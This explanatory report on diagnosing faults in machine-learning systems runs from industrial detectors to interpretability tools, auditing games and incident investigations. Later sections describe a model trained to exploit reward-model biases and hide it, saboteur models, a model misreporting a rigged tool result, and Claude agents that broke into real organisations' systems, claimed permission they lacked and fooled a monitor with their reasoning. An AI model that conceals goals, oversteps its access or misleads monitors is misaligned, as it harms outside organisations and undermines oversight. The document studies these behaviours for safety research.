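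Even with the right inputs, an explanation may be too coarse to separate two faults. *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers* (Hsu, Frusque and colleagues, 2025) studies the switches that interrupt current in a power grid. These switches operate rarely and utilities have few labelled examples of their faults, so the team designed a detector that trains only on healthy data. They recorded one laboratory breaker opening 340 times, using three vibration sensors attached to it and a microphone nearby. In 280 of these openings, the spring was 10% too tight or too slack, the damper oil was too thin, or the breaker had both a slack spring and thin oil.

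The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on healthy openings, it reconstructs unfamiliar vibrations badly. The team set the alarm threshold at the average reconstruction error for healthy openings plus three standard deviations, and the detector caught 275 of the 280 faulty openings. All 60 healthy openings appear to have been used to train or tune the network, so the experiment provides no independent estimate of the detector's false alarm rate.

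To move from detecting faults to diagnosing them, the researchers used software to sort the openings into five groups by similarity. They then trained a small classifier to reproduce the groups and used integrated gradients to find which parts of a recording determined its group. The raw maps were hard to read, so they condensed each one into a grid of four frequency bands and five time intervals. For a breaker with thin damper oil and a normal spring, the grid highlighted high frequencies between 100 and 300 milliseconds after the start, when the recording contains an extra vibration.

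The grids for a slack spring looked much the same whether or not the oil was also thin. The grouping also confused the two conditions in 13 of 124 openings. A technician who relied on the explanation might therefore replace the spring and leave a worn damper in place. Hsu and colleagues knew the true faults because they had introduced them, but they did not test the grids on the experts meant to read them. They also studied only one breaker. Even healthy openings from two days formed visibly separate clusters, although the faults changed the vibrations much more than the date did.

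### Predicting alarms before they happen

A cause comes before its effect, so one way to narrow the search for a fault's cause is to look only at signals that precede the alarm. *Investigating Failure Patterns in Particle Accelerator Infrastructures with Explainable Deep Learning* (Cartier-Michaud, Felsberger and colleagues, 2020) outlines how researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have tried this on accelerators. A neural network learns to predict from past monitoring signals whether an alarm will follow. An explanation of the prediction can then draw attention to early signs of trouble, called precursors.

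In *Explainable Deep Learning for Fault Prognostics in Complex Systems*, Felsberger, Apollonio and colleagues (2020) first applied their method to synthetic data with known root causes, which it identified correctly. With data from a real accelerator, the networks made accurate predictions after training on fewer than ten examples of an error, as long as the data had captured the precursors. That is impressive, since a well-run plant has few failures to learn from. But predictions are easier to check than diagnosed causes, because an operator can wait to see whether the alarm comes. The researchers present the method as a potential aid to the experts who operate such machines.

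Felsberger's doctoral thesis, *Quantitative Methods for Data Driven Reliability Optimization of Engineered Systems* (2020), explains why CERN might need such an aid. Engineers traditionally list by hand the ways a system can fail, which gets harder as systems become larger and more interconnected. The thesis also warns that the quality of the recorded data remains crucial and recommends changes to routine data collection.

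However, a precursor is not necessarily a cause. If the alarm in the leak example sounded only after an hour of abnormal flow, the controller's response would also be a precursor.

Later work at CERN suggests that interpretable methods can also improve detection. Obermair (2024), in *Interpretable Fault Prediction for CERN Energy Frontier Colliders*, tested one on a system that protects the main magnets of the Large Hadron Collider. The method detected 113 of 116 faults, compared with 99 for the existing tool. These counts exclude false alarms, which also matter to the people who respond to them.

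### Tracing an alarm back through the plant

An engineer with a diagram of the leaking plant would correct the ranking quickly. The diagram shows that the pressure controller moves the flow valve, so the engineer would expect flow to change after pressure does, and would look for what disturbed the pressure. A causal graph encodes this knowledge for software, with arrows from leak to pressure and from pressure to flow. The software starts from an abnormal reading and follows the arrows backwards until it reaches an abnormality that no other abnormality explains.

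Klein, Malburg and Bergmann (2025), in *Combining informed data-driven anomaly detection with knowledge graphs for root cause analysis*, measured how much this kind of knowledge helps. They injected faults with 28 different labels into a small model of a factory with five workstations and 61 data streams. A neural network trained on normal operation flagged unusual four-second windows of data. To explain a flag, the software replaced one stream at a time with the same stream from the most similar normal window. If the replacement made the flagged window look more normal, the software treated that stream as a possible source of the anomaly.

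The researchers used expert knowledge to list the sensor streams relevant to each fault. The top-ranked stream was on that list for only 25% of the anomalies that the network correctly detected, so an engineer who checked that sensor first would usually have started in the wrong place.

Klein and colleagues then looked up the suspect streams in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It recorded each stream's component, how that component can fail and the symptoms of each failure. The software could therefore rule out a fault if the component was not running at the time or the expected symptoms were missing. These checks roughly halved the number of wrong suggestions. With them, the system found the correct fault or component for 60% of the detected anomalies. It suggested about four fault labels or two components for each correct one, whereas a random search would take an average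 of 14 labels or 7.5 components.

That leaves 40% of the detected anomalies without a correct answer. A broader search that returned every fault in the same workstation found the right one more than 90% of the time, but also produced many more wrong suggestions. The team then deleted some links to imitate the gaps in a real plant's records, and exact searches became much less useful. Methods that estimate missing links from similar ones worked better, though not as well as they did with a complete graph. The true faults were known throughout, and the study reports no trial with maintenance engineers.

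Bohne, Windler and Atzmueller (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Multimodal Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection*, use a graph to guide the whole diagnosis. The diagnosis starts with an error code, which the graph links to suspect components. A neural network classifies the signal from each suspect component as normal or anomalous. Whenever it finds an anomaly, the program checks every component that could have affected the anomalous one, and it continues until it has a path from the probable root cause to the symptom. An engineer can read this path as an explanation and inspect the signal behind each step.

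The researchers tested the program on randomly generated systems of 129 components, where the causes of the faults were known. When the signal classifiers were perfect, the program solved every case. With one faulty component, few links and classifiers that were 95–99% accurate, the program found 94% of the true fault paths on average. With more links and classifiers that were 90–95% accurate, it found 47%.

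Small error rates cause large errors in the program's results because it makes so many checks. A classifier that is 95% accurate will wrongly flag about five of every 100 healthy components, and each false anomaly starts a search for causes that don't exist. In one system with 35 true fault paths, the program's count was off by 9,802. These tests involved no engineers or real machines, although the group had previously demonstrated the approach on cars.

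A physical model adds quantities to the links. If 12 litres of water enter a stretch of pipe each second, 11 leave it and none accumulates, then 1 litre a second is escaping between the two meters. This holds whatever flow the controller sets, so the controller's response can't mask the leak.

Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory built a diagnostic program called PRO-AID. It contains equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which should all balance when the plant is working properly. When a part has a fault, the equations that involve it stop balancing, and the combination of unbalanced equations serves as the fault's signature. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, tested PRO-AID on equipment that purifies liquid sodium.

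To create a known fault, the facility's staff added 10°C to the reading of one temperature sensor on a heat exchanger during operation. About a minute later, five equations no longer balanced. Of the temperature sensors around the heat exchanger, only the altered one appears in all five, and the overall pattern matched a fault in that sensor and none of the eight other faults on the program's list. A language model, GPT-4, then put the diagnosis into words and answered questions about it, but it did not help find the fault. The test covered only one fault, and the paper does not measure whether the explanations helped operators.

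### Explaining afterwards or building the physics in

Dave and colleagues argue that purely data-driven methods may not give operators useful explanations, because such methods lack the causal relations found in a physical model. PRO-AID can show why it chose one fault and excluded the others. As with other readable models, its explanation consists of the steps that produced the diagnosis.

Building knowledge of the plant into a learned detector can also improve it in ways an accuracy test would miss. Klein and colleagues restricted one of their networks to relationships between data streams that are connected in the knowledge graph. Without the restriction, the network detected anomalies about as well but learned many relationships with no obvious causal basis. A similar restriction on another detector doubled how often its top-ranked stream was relevant.

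The main objection is the amount of work. The knowledge graph for Klein and colleagues' small model factory contains nearly 5,600 logical statements, and someone would have to write and maintain many more for a real one. PRO-AID needs a minimum set of sensors to fit its equations, and it can diagnose only the faults its designers included. Maged and colleagues note that methods based on physical models suit small systems with few inputs, and that their performance drops sharply when something the model leaves out disturbs the plant. A wrong equation could also produce a clear and convincing explanation of a fault that isn't there.

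Explanations made afterwards avoid most of this work. Engineers can add them to a detector already in use without needing a theory of the machine. It would be very difficult to write equations that predict how slightly thin damper oil changes the sound of a circuit breaker, but Hsu and colleagues' network could detect the change after training on 60 or fewer healthy openings. Maged and colleagues find that explanations made afterwards are more common in fault detection, which they take as a sign that engineers put performance ahead of interpretability.

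The choice should probably depend on the equipment. Heat exchangers and pipes obey simple conservation laws and often have enough sensors to check them, so it makes sense to build those laws into the detector. For vibration and sound, a learned detector is usually the practical option, and a graph of the plant's layout can help engineers trace its alarms to a component. Even with the graph, an attribution method is worth running on the learned detector to catch model faults, such as a steering-sensor diagnosis that depends on the fuel level.

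## Tracing a fault to its root cause

The engineer with the leaking plant could work back from the alarm to the leak because a diagram showed which controller moves which valve. Nobody has a readable diagram of a neural network, so engineers usually have to find out why a model failed by experimenting, changing one thing and seeing whether the failure still happens.

An explanation becomes a diagnosis when it includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise. For example, a classifier's reliance on a photographer's tag explains its answer, and the claim that it would not have recognised the horse without the tag turns that explanation into a diagnosis. Lapuschkin and colleagues could test this claim by cutting out the tag. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea to David Hume and its modern form to the philosopher David Lewis. On Lewis's definition,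 an event E causally depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. An intervention tests the second condition. Neural networks suit this test unusually well because engineers can set any input or activation to any value and run the model again, whereas they cannot rerun a past pump failure.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The researchers asked Gemma 3, a language model from Google, to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to one less than its first value, then adds its second value, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma got the top of the range wrong, as if "max" were a limit. The model was misled by the parameter names rather than unable to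 do the arithmetic. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code alone, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

An AI agent ran these experiments. It typically tries 10 to 15 edits for each odd behaviour, including some to rule out other possible causes. An investigation costs about two dollars, so engineers have little reason not to test a suspicion about a prompt.

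### Four levels of cause

The experiment with Gemma established which input triggers the error. It did not show what happens inside the network when it processes those names, which training examples taught it to respond that way, or why anyone chose those examples. Karvonen and colleagues are careful about this, and define their explanations as claims about behaviour only. A full diagnosis would cover all four levels, which are easier to see in the bearing networks that Vieira and colleagues studied:

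| Level | In the bearing network | What a correction would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering input | A recording from a newly fitted bearing | Sending it to a human analyst fixes one diagnosis |
| Internal mechanism | Features that identify individual bearings | Suppressing them might help this network, or leave it with little to go on |
| Training data | Many recordings of few bearings | Retraining on more bearings should improve the network |
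| Decision | Testing on the same bearings used for training | Keeping test bearings separate would expose the fault in later networks |

Which level counts as the root cause depends on what the engineer wants to prevent from happening again. Tracing the fault to the training data is enough to get this network working again, but a company that commissions a new network every year should trace it further, to the decision about testing, as investigators of serious incidents generally have to.

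The deeper levels are harder to test. Editing an input takes seconds and editing activations takes some skill, but testing a claim about training data requires retraining the model, which can be very expensive for a large language model. Investigators may therefore be tempted to test only the easier links in the causal chain and infer the rest.

That inference can fail. Mueller gives a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life, since without it there would have been no danger. The chain as a whole fails Lewis's test even though each link passes it. Mueller expects this to be common in neural networks, where many components influence each other at once. To establish a root cause, engineers need to change the suspected root and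 check whether the failure itself changes, not only the next link.

### Diagnoses that could turn out to be wrong

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's inner workings should meet scientific standards. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that repeated runs and different inputs lead to the same mechanism; and predictive, meaning that it implies something about untested conditions. The diagnosis of Gemma's error does well by these standards, at least as a claim about behaviour. Renaming the parameters could have refuted it, the effect held over 30 attempts, and the diagnosis implies that other names suggesting a range should cause errors too. A vaguer claim, such as "Gemma gets confused by code", would fail because almost any result is compatible with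 it.

Lee and colleagues focus mainly on claims about features, which are patterns in a network's activations that researchers associate with a concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They test what a feature does by steering, which means strengthening or weakening it while the model runs and watching the output.

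The paper finds three weaknesses in such tests. Steering one feature often changes several behaviours, so an engineer who suppresses a fault this way may break something else. The same change can also work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case, researchers identified a feature associated with refusing requests in chat conversations, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Different features, or different interpretations of one feature, can still fit the evidence equally well. Suppose a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor a man. Researchers find a neuron that is active whenever this happens. If every doctor in their data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent "doctor" or "male". Only the first interpretation means that the model infers a person's gender from their job. More data of the same kind would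 not distinguish the two interpretations, but a sentence about a male nurse would help.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict by way of concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show how a model weights parts of its input | No | No | No |
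| Probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and their judgement of pictures in the falsifiability column seems too harsh. A heatmap can't be true or false the way a sentence can, but an engineer can use it to make a claim that could be shown to be false, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. Whether a diagnosis is falsifiable depends more on what the engineer claims than on which tool suggested it.

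### When removing a cause changes nothing

Even a well-designed intervention can miss a cause. Suppose a model's output is the larger of two signals, y = max(a, b), and both signals equal 1. Removing either signal by setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, so on Lewis's test the output depends on neither. But removing both changes the output to 0.

Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Philosophers call it overdetermination. Engineers can expose it by removing both signals together, or by working in the opposite direction: start with both signals at 0 and restore one of them. How well each test works depends on how the signals combine:

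| Output | Both signals at 1 | After removing one | Both signals at 0 | After restoring one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removal misses the causes in the top row, and restoration misses those in the middle row. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves this more generally for networks of such combinations. It also points out that most methods for mapping the components behind a behaviour rely on removal, so they can't fully recover causes that back each other up.

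SHAP avoids the problem in this small case. Whichever signal it reveals first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each signal gets a share of 0.5. This is harder at scale, because a thousand components form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and nobody knows in advance which ones to test together. Mueller suggests searching step by step and testing in both directions.

A related pattern, in which a backup component takes over when engineers remove the main one, is easier to detect. Researchers have found such backups in language models by removing a known component and checking which others become important afterwards. Exact overdetermination may be rarer. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, where causes usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

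Redundant causes could still matter for training data. Suppose either of two batches of examples is enough to produce the same fault in a model. An engineer removes one batch, retrains, sees the fault again and concludes that the batch was not a cause. Testing the other batch in the same way leads to the same conclusion, yet the engineer must remove both to prevent the fault from recurring. If a fault disappears when a batch is removed, that is good evidence that the batch contributed, but the batch may have contributed even if the fault remains.

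### Natural language autoencoders

All of these tests start from a suspected cause. A fault in a large language model has an enormous number of possible causes, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic have built a tool that proposes some in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to Claude, the company's family of language models.

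A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of activations for each token at each layer. The tool takes the activations for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. Call this list h. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h and writes a few short paragraphs, z, describing it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the text z and tries to recover the original numbers. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

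L = E‖h − AR(z)‖².

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, the double bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers, and E is the average over many activations and many sampled texts. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The trained tools reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text failed to capture 20–40% of the variation.

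Untrained copies of Claude produce nonsense when they receive activations in place of words, so the team first trained the verbalizer to produce another Claude model's summaries of the text behind each activation. That brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4. The team then raised it further with reinforcement learning, which makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

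This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have developed a private code. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions concern anything that affects Claude's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose opening line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to Claude's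 activations. When this change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the verses came out garbled. Lee and colleagues criticize this inconsistency. Still, the edit would be unlikely to work at all if the description had nothing to do with the model's choice of rhyme.

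### The model that answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. One replied in Russian to an English prompt from a distressed user who was drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room.

The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the obvious suspected cause, appeared. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", Claude still replied in Russian, so the word was not necessary. It may still have contributed, since other cues could have been enough to produce the Russian reply without it.

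The team then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. References to the language Claude would eventually use appeared well before the switch. References to other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not mentioning foreign languages indiscriminately.

The model looked for signs of another language in ordinary English prompts and then answered in that language. The researchers suspected that this came from faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such pairs can predict the response better if it guesses the prompt's original language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

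Other tools support parts of the diagnosis. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes analyzing the same prompt with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. At the word "next", well before the mention of vodka, the oracle's answer was that "the text opens with Russian". A sparse autoencoder feature associated with Russia became active at the same word. These checks are only partly independent, because all three tools use the same model's activations, and the oracle and the verbalizer are both language models that could make similar mistakes. The discovery in the training data is stronger evidence, because it didn't depend on reading activations correctly and a wrong hypothesis would probably not have led to it.

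Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't describe an experiment in which they corrected or removed the faulty pairs, retrained the model and counted the replies in the wrong language. The system card, which doesn't mention the faulty pairs, attributes the switching to earlier versions of the model. This suggests that the switching stopped or became rarer, but many things change between versions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further than the technical paper and calls the pairs the data "that caused this".

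That is probably right, but the evidence shows only that the model's activations reflected another language before it switched, and that the training data contained examples likely to teach this. The link between the two is an inference. A direct test would train two copies of the same early version of the model, one with the faulty pairs and one with corrected pairs, and compare their answers to the same English prompts. Even a smaller model would provide some evidence. It is unclear from the published accounts how the faulty pairs got into the training data, or whether anything now stops more from getting in. Both are questions about the fourth level.

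Someone might have suspected the faulty translations without the autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues wrote a description of the language switching that left out its cause, and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses, ten times each. Opus 4.1 listed the faulty translations first in nine of its ten attempts. Opus 4.5 listed them first in three attempts and among its first three guesses in six. Neither model could have read about the case, because their training data predate the paper. The researchers knew the cause when they wrote the description, which may have made it easier to guess. Even so, an engineer with this problem should probably ask a language model for hypotheses before spending days analyzing activations.

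### Auditing models with planted faults

Engineers rarely learn the true cause of a real failure, so it is hard to measure how often a tool leads to the right diagnosis. One solution is to create a fault with a known cause and test whether people can find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged teams of researchers to find it, which they called an auditing game.

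Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that seeks high scores from its reward model, the automatic grader that scores a language model's answers during training. The variant was first trained on invented documents about a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. An auditor who notices the chocolate has found a symptom, but to succeed must discover that the model has learned about reward-model biases and is exploiting them.

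People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. An agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, as human investigators do. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

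Searching the training data was one of the main things that helped auditors win. The sparse autoencoder helped too, but only if its own training had included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that it may have worked as an indirect way of searching for those documents. An indirect search would be little use when the examples that caused the fault are rare or the auditor can't see the data.

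They therefore trained a natural language autoencoder on general text only and gave it to an agent with no access to the model's training data. According to Anthropic's summary, agents found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of audits with this tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the model's activations and found a reference to known biases of reward models. These rates can't be compared with the earlier 13%, because the newer study used a different agent and setup.

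The tool also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It made no difference for agents that could search only the early data, which contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found them almost immediately. An engineer who can search the training data and has some idea of where to look should start by searching it.

Two details suggest that real audits would be harder. The autoencoder that succeeded read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a relevant feature. One that read a later layer detected individual biases but never the reward model. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The second detail is the 12–15% success rate, which means that most reports are wrong or incomplete. If ten audits were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 72–80%, but the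 engineer would also have eight or nine failed reports and need a way to tell which report to believe.

The game also doesn't show how likely players are to accuse a harmless model, since they all know there is something to find. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three saboteurs. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This result is encouraging, but five models is a very small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. AuditBench, Anthropic's collection of 56 language models with planted behaviours, now provides a broader test bed.

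Planted faults may also be unusually easy to see. Karvonen and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind tends to leave traces in the activations that are unrelated to the current prompt. If the prompt is about baking a cake, activations that refer to reward models are clearly odd. Ordinary errors more often come from something in the prompt, such as the names of two parameters, and finding those in the activations is unsurprising.

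### Invented details

The descriptions from a natural language autoencoder can contain false statements. In the test with the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt. Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, named a specific Korean chronicle that was not mentioned in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were frequent and did not become rarer with more training, even as the reconstructions improved.

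Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the scoring, because a text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what it does. Similarly, a guest at a party can point out "the man drinking a martini" and be understood, even if the man's glass contains water. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions how much can be inferred from a single reconstruction score about the individual claims in a description, since an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the claims are true.

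Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this test can't reliably show whether a particular claim is true.

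The researchers worked out these rules using claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. The claims that matter most for a diagnosis are about what the model was doing with the text, and there is nothing to check them against. Anthropic therefore uses the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which it tries to confirm by other methods.

In another case from Opus 4.6, researchers gave the model a problem whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The researchers first found features related to deception in its activations, which suggested that it may have been deliberately misreporting the result. They then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. The graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and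 that this answer had outweighed the tool's. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported number. This suggests that the model registered the mismatch as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone.

An attribution graph is still an estimate, and it also relies on features. But this diagnosis is testable. If the model uses the tool's answer only when it has none of its own, it should faithfully report a rigged result for a problem too hard to solve while reading. If it misreports those results too, the innocent explanation becomes less likely.

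Karvonen and colleagues measured how much such tools help with ordinary errors. They showed an AI agent a conversation containing odd behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, then asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour substantially. The researchers had already run each experiment. Some agents could also use a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools helped across 1,294 questions about Gemma 3. The natural language autoencoder changed the agent's AUC, here the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, by −0.012, which is indistinguishable from zero. More calls to the tools, different prompts and agents from other companies made no meaningful difference.

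The descriptions usually mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among changes that really did affect the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that one caused the other. The agent had to guess the connection, much as an engineer does with a list of the top-ranked sensors. The test favours causes that someone can find by editing the prompt, and the tools might be more useful for faults with no such trigger. The result is still a bad sign, because nobody can check the tools' explanations for those faults.

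Researchers are trying to make the descriptions more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the verbalizer to narrow down the range of activations that fit its description, rather than aim at a single one. In three open models, this slowed the growth of invented details without making the descriptions less informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) add a short final stage of training in which another model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones, which substantially improved accuracy. When they applied the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague, which made its descriptions useless for finding a fault.

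Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions could reveal why a model had made a mistake. They showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to find out whether the square had caused the mistake or the model would have made it anyway. They then had a second AI model judge, from the description alone, which of the two had happened. The second model's performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not during the next 400. Better autoencoder designs didn't help much either.

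One possible reason, they suggest, is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. A diagnosis needs that information because it compares two runs of the model, and an activation records only one. If they are right, even a perfectly truthful description would identify only a possible cause, and the engineer would still have to run the model again without it.

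## Investigating incidents involving AI agents

Investigators of a real failure have no known cause to check their conclusions against, as they would in an audit of a planted fault, and the evidence can mislead them. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The company published one explanation within a week and a different one in September.

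The models were working as agents, carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computers. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside company had built, gave it access.

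| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Lost contact with its target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped after recognising the company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four separate runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one |
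| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried eight times in all to give up, and broke into an outsider's machine |

Anthropic's July account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered the first three incidents and relied on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models believed this, "arguably reasonably", and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to act as intended.

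Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew that judgement. It regretted basing such strong claims about the models' beliefs solely on what the models had written. It now diagnosed two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (tending to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm).

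### Reading the reasoning and asking questions

Both accounts describe the same passage from Mythos 5's reasoning. The model wrote that a security check looked like the real internet, and that publishing its package there would be a real attack and unacceptable. One action later, it decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic treated this as a mistake in July, then tested in September whether the model could get the answer right.

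The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the output that the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time and without context. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had treated only 1% as a sign of the real internet and 72% as part of the simulation, and had not considered the question for the other 27%. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the copies were asked directly whether the output was real. That would explain why the original model often didn't consider the question, but not why it so often wrongly concluded that the output was simulated.

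Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, about 15% did, and by the time it published the package, almost none did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

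Some of Mythos 5's answers contradicted each other. When it acknowledged a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it switched to claiming certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

Contradictions show that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Opus 4.7 claimed in 75% of its answers that it had permission to attack the real company. When the researchers asked who had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the permission did not cover them. The model may have realized that its earlier claim was false, or it may have conceded because it tends to agree with pointed questions. Anthropic found that the wording of a question often changed the answer.

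Mythos 5's written reasoning misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the records included the reasoning. It flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results.

### Re-running a model with edited evidence

Investigators can restart a language model partway through an incident, because its next step depends only on its parameters, its input text and some randomness. They cut off the record at a chosen point, edit it, and run the model from there many times. In Anthropic's longer re-runs, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems, so the experiments did not affect any real systems.

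Karvonen and colleagues used the same kind of intervention on Gemma's coding error, but here the run lasted for hours. The table shows how often each model kept acting against the real systems. The figures come from different points and cover different numbers of steps, so they are comparable only within one model.

| Model | Change to the record | Share of re-runs that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
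| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that the host was real | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

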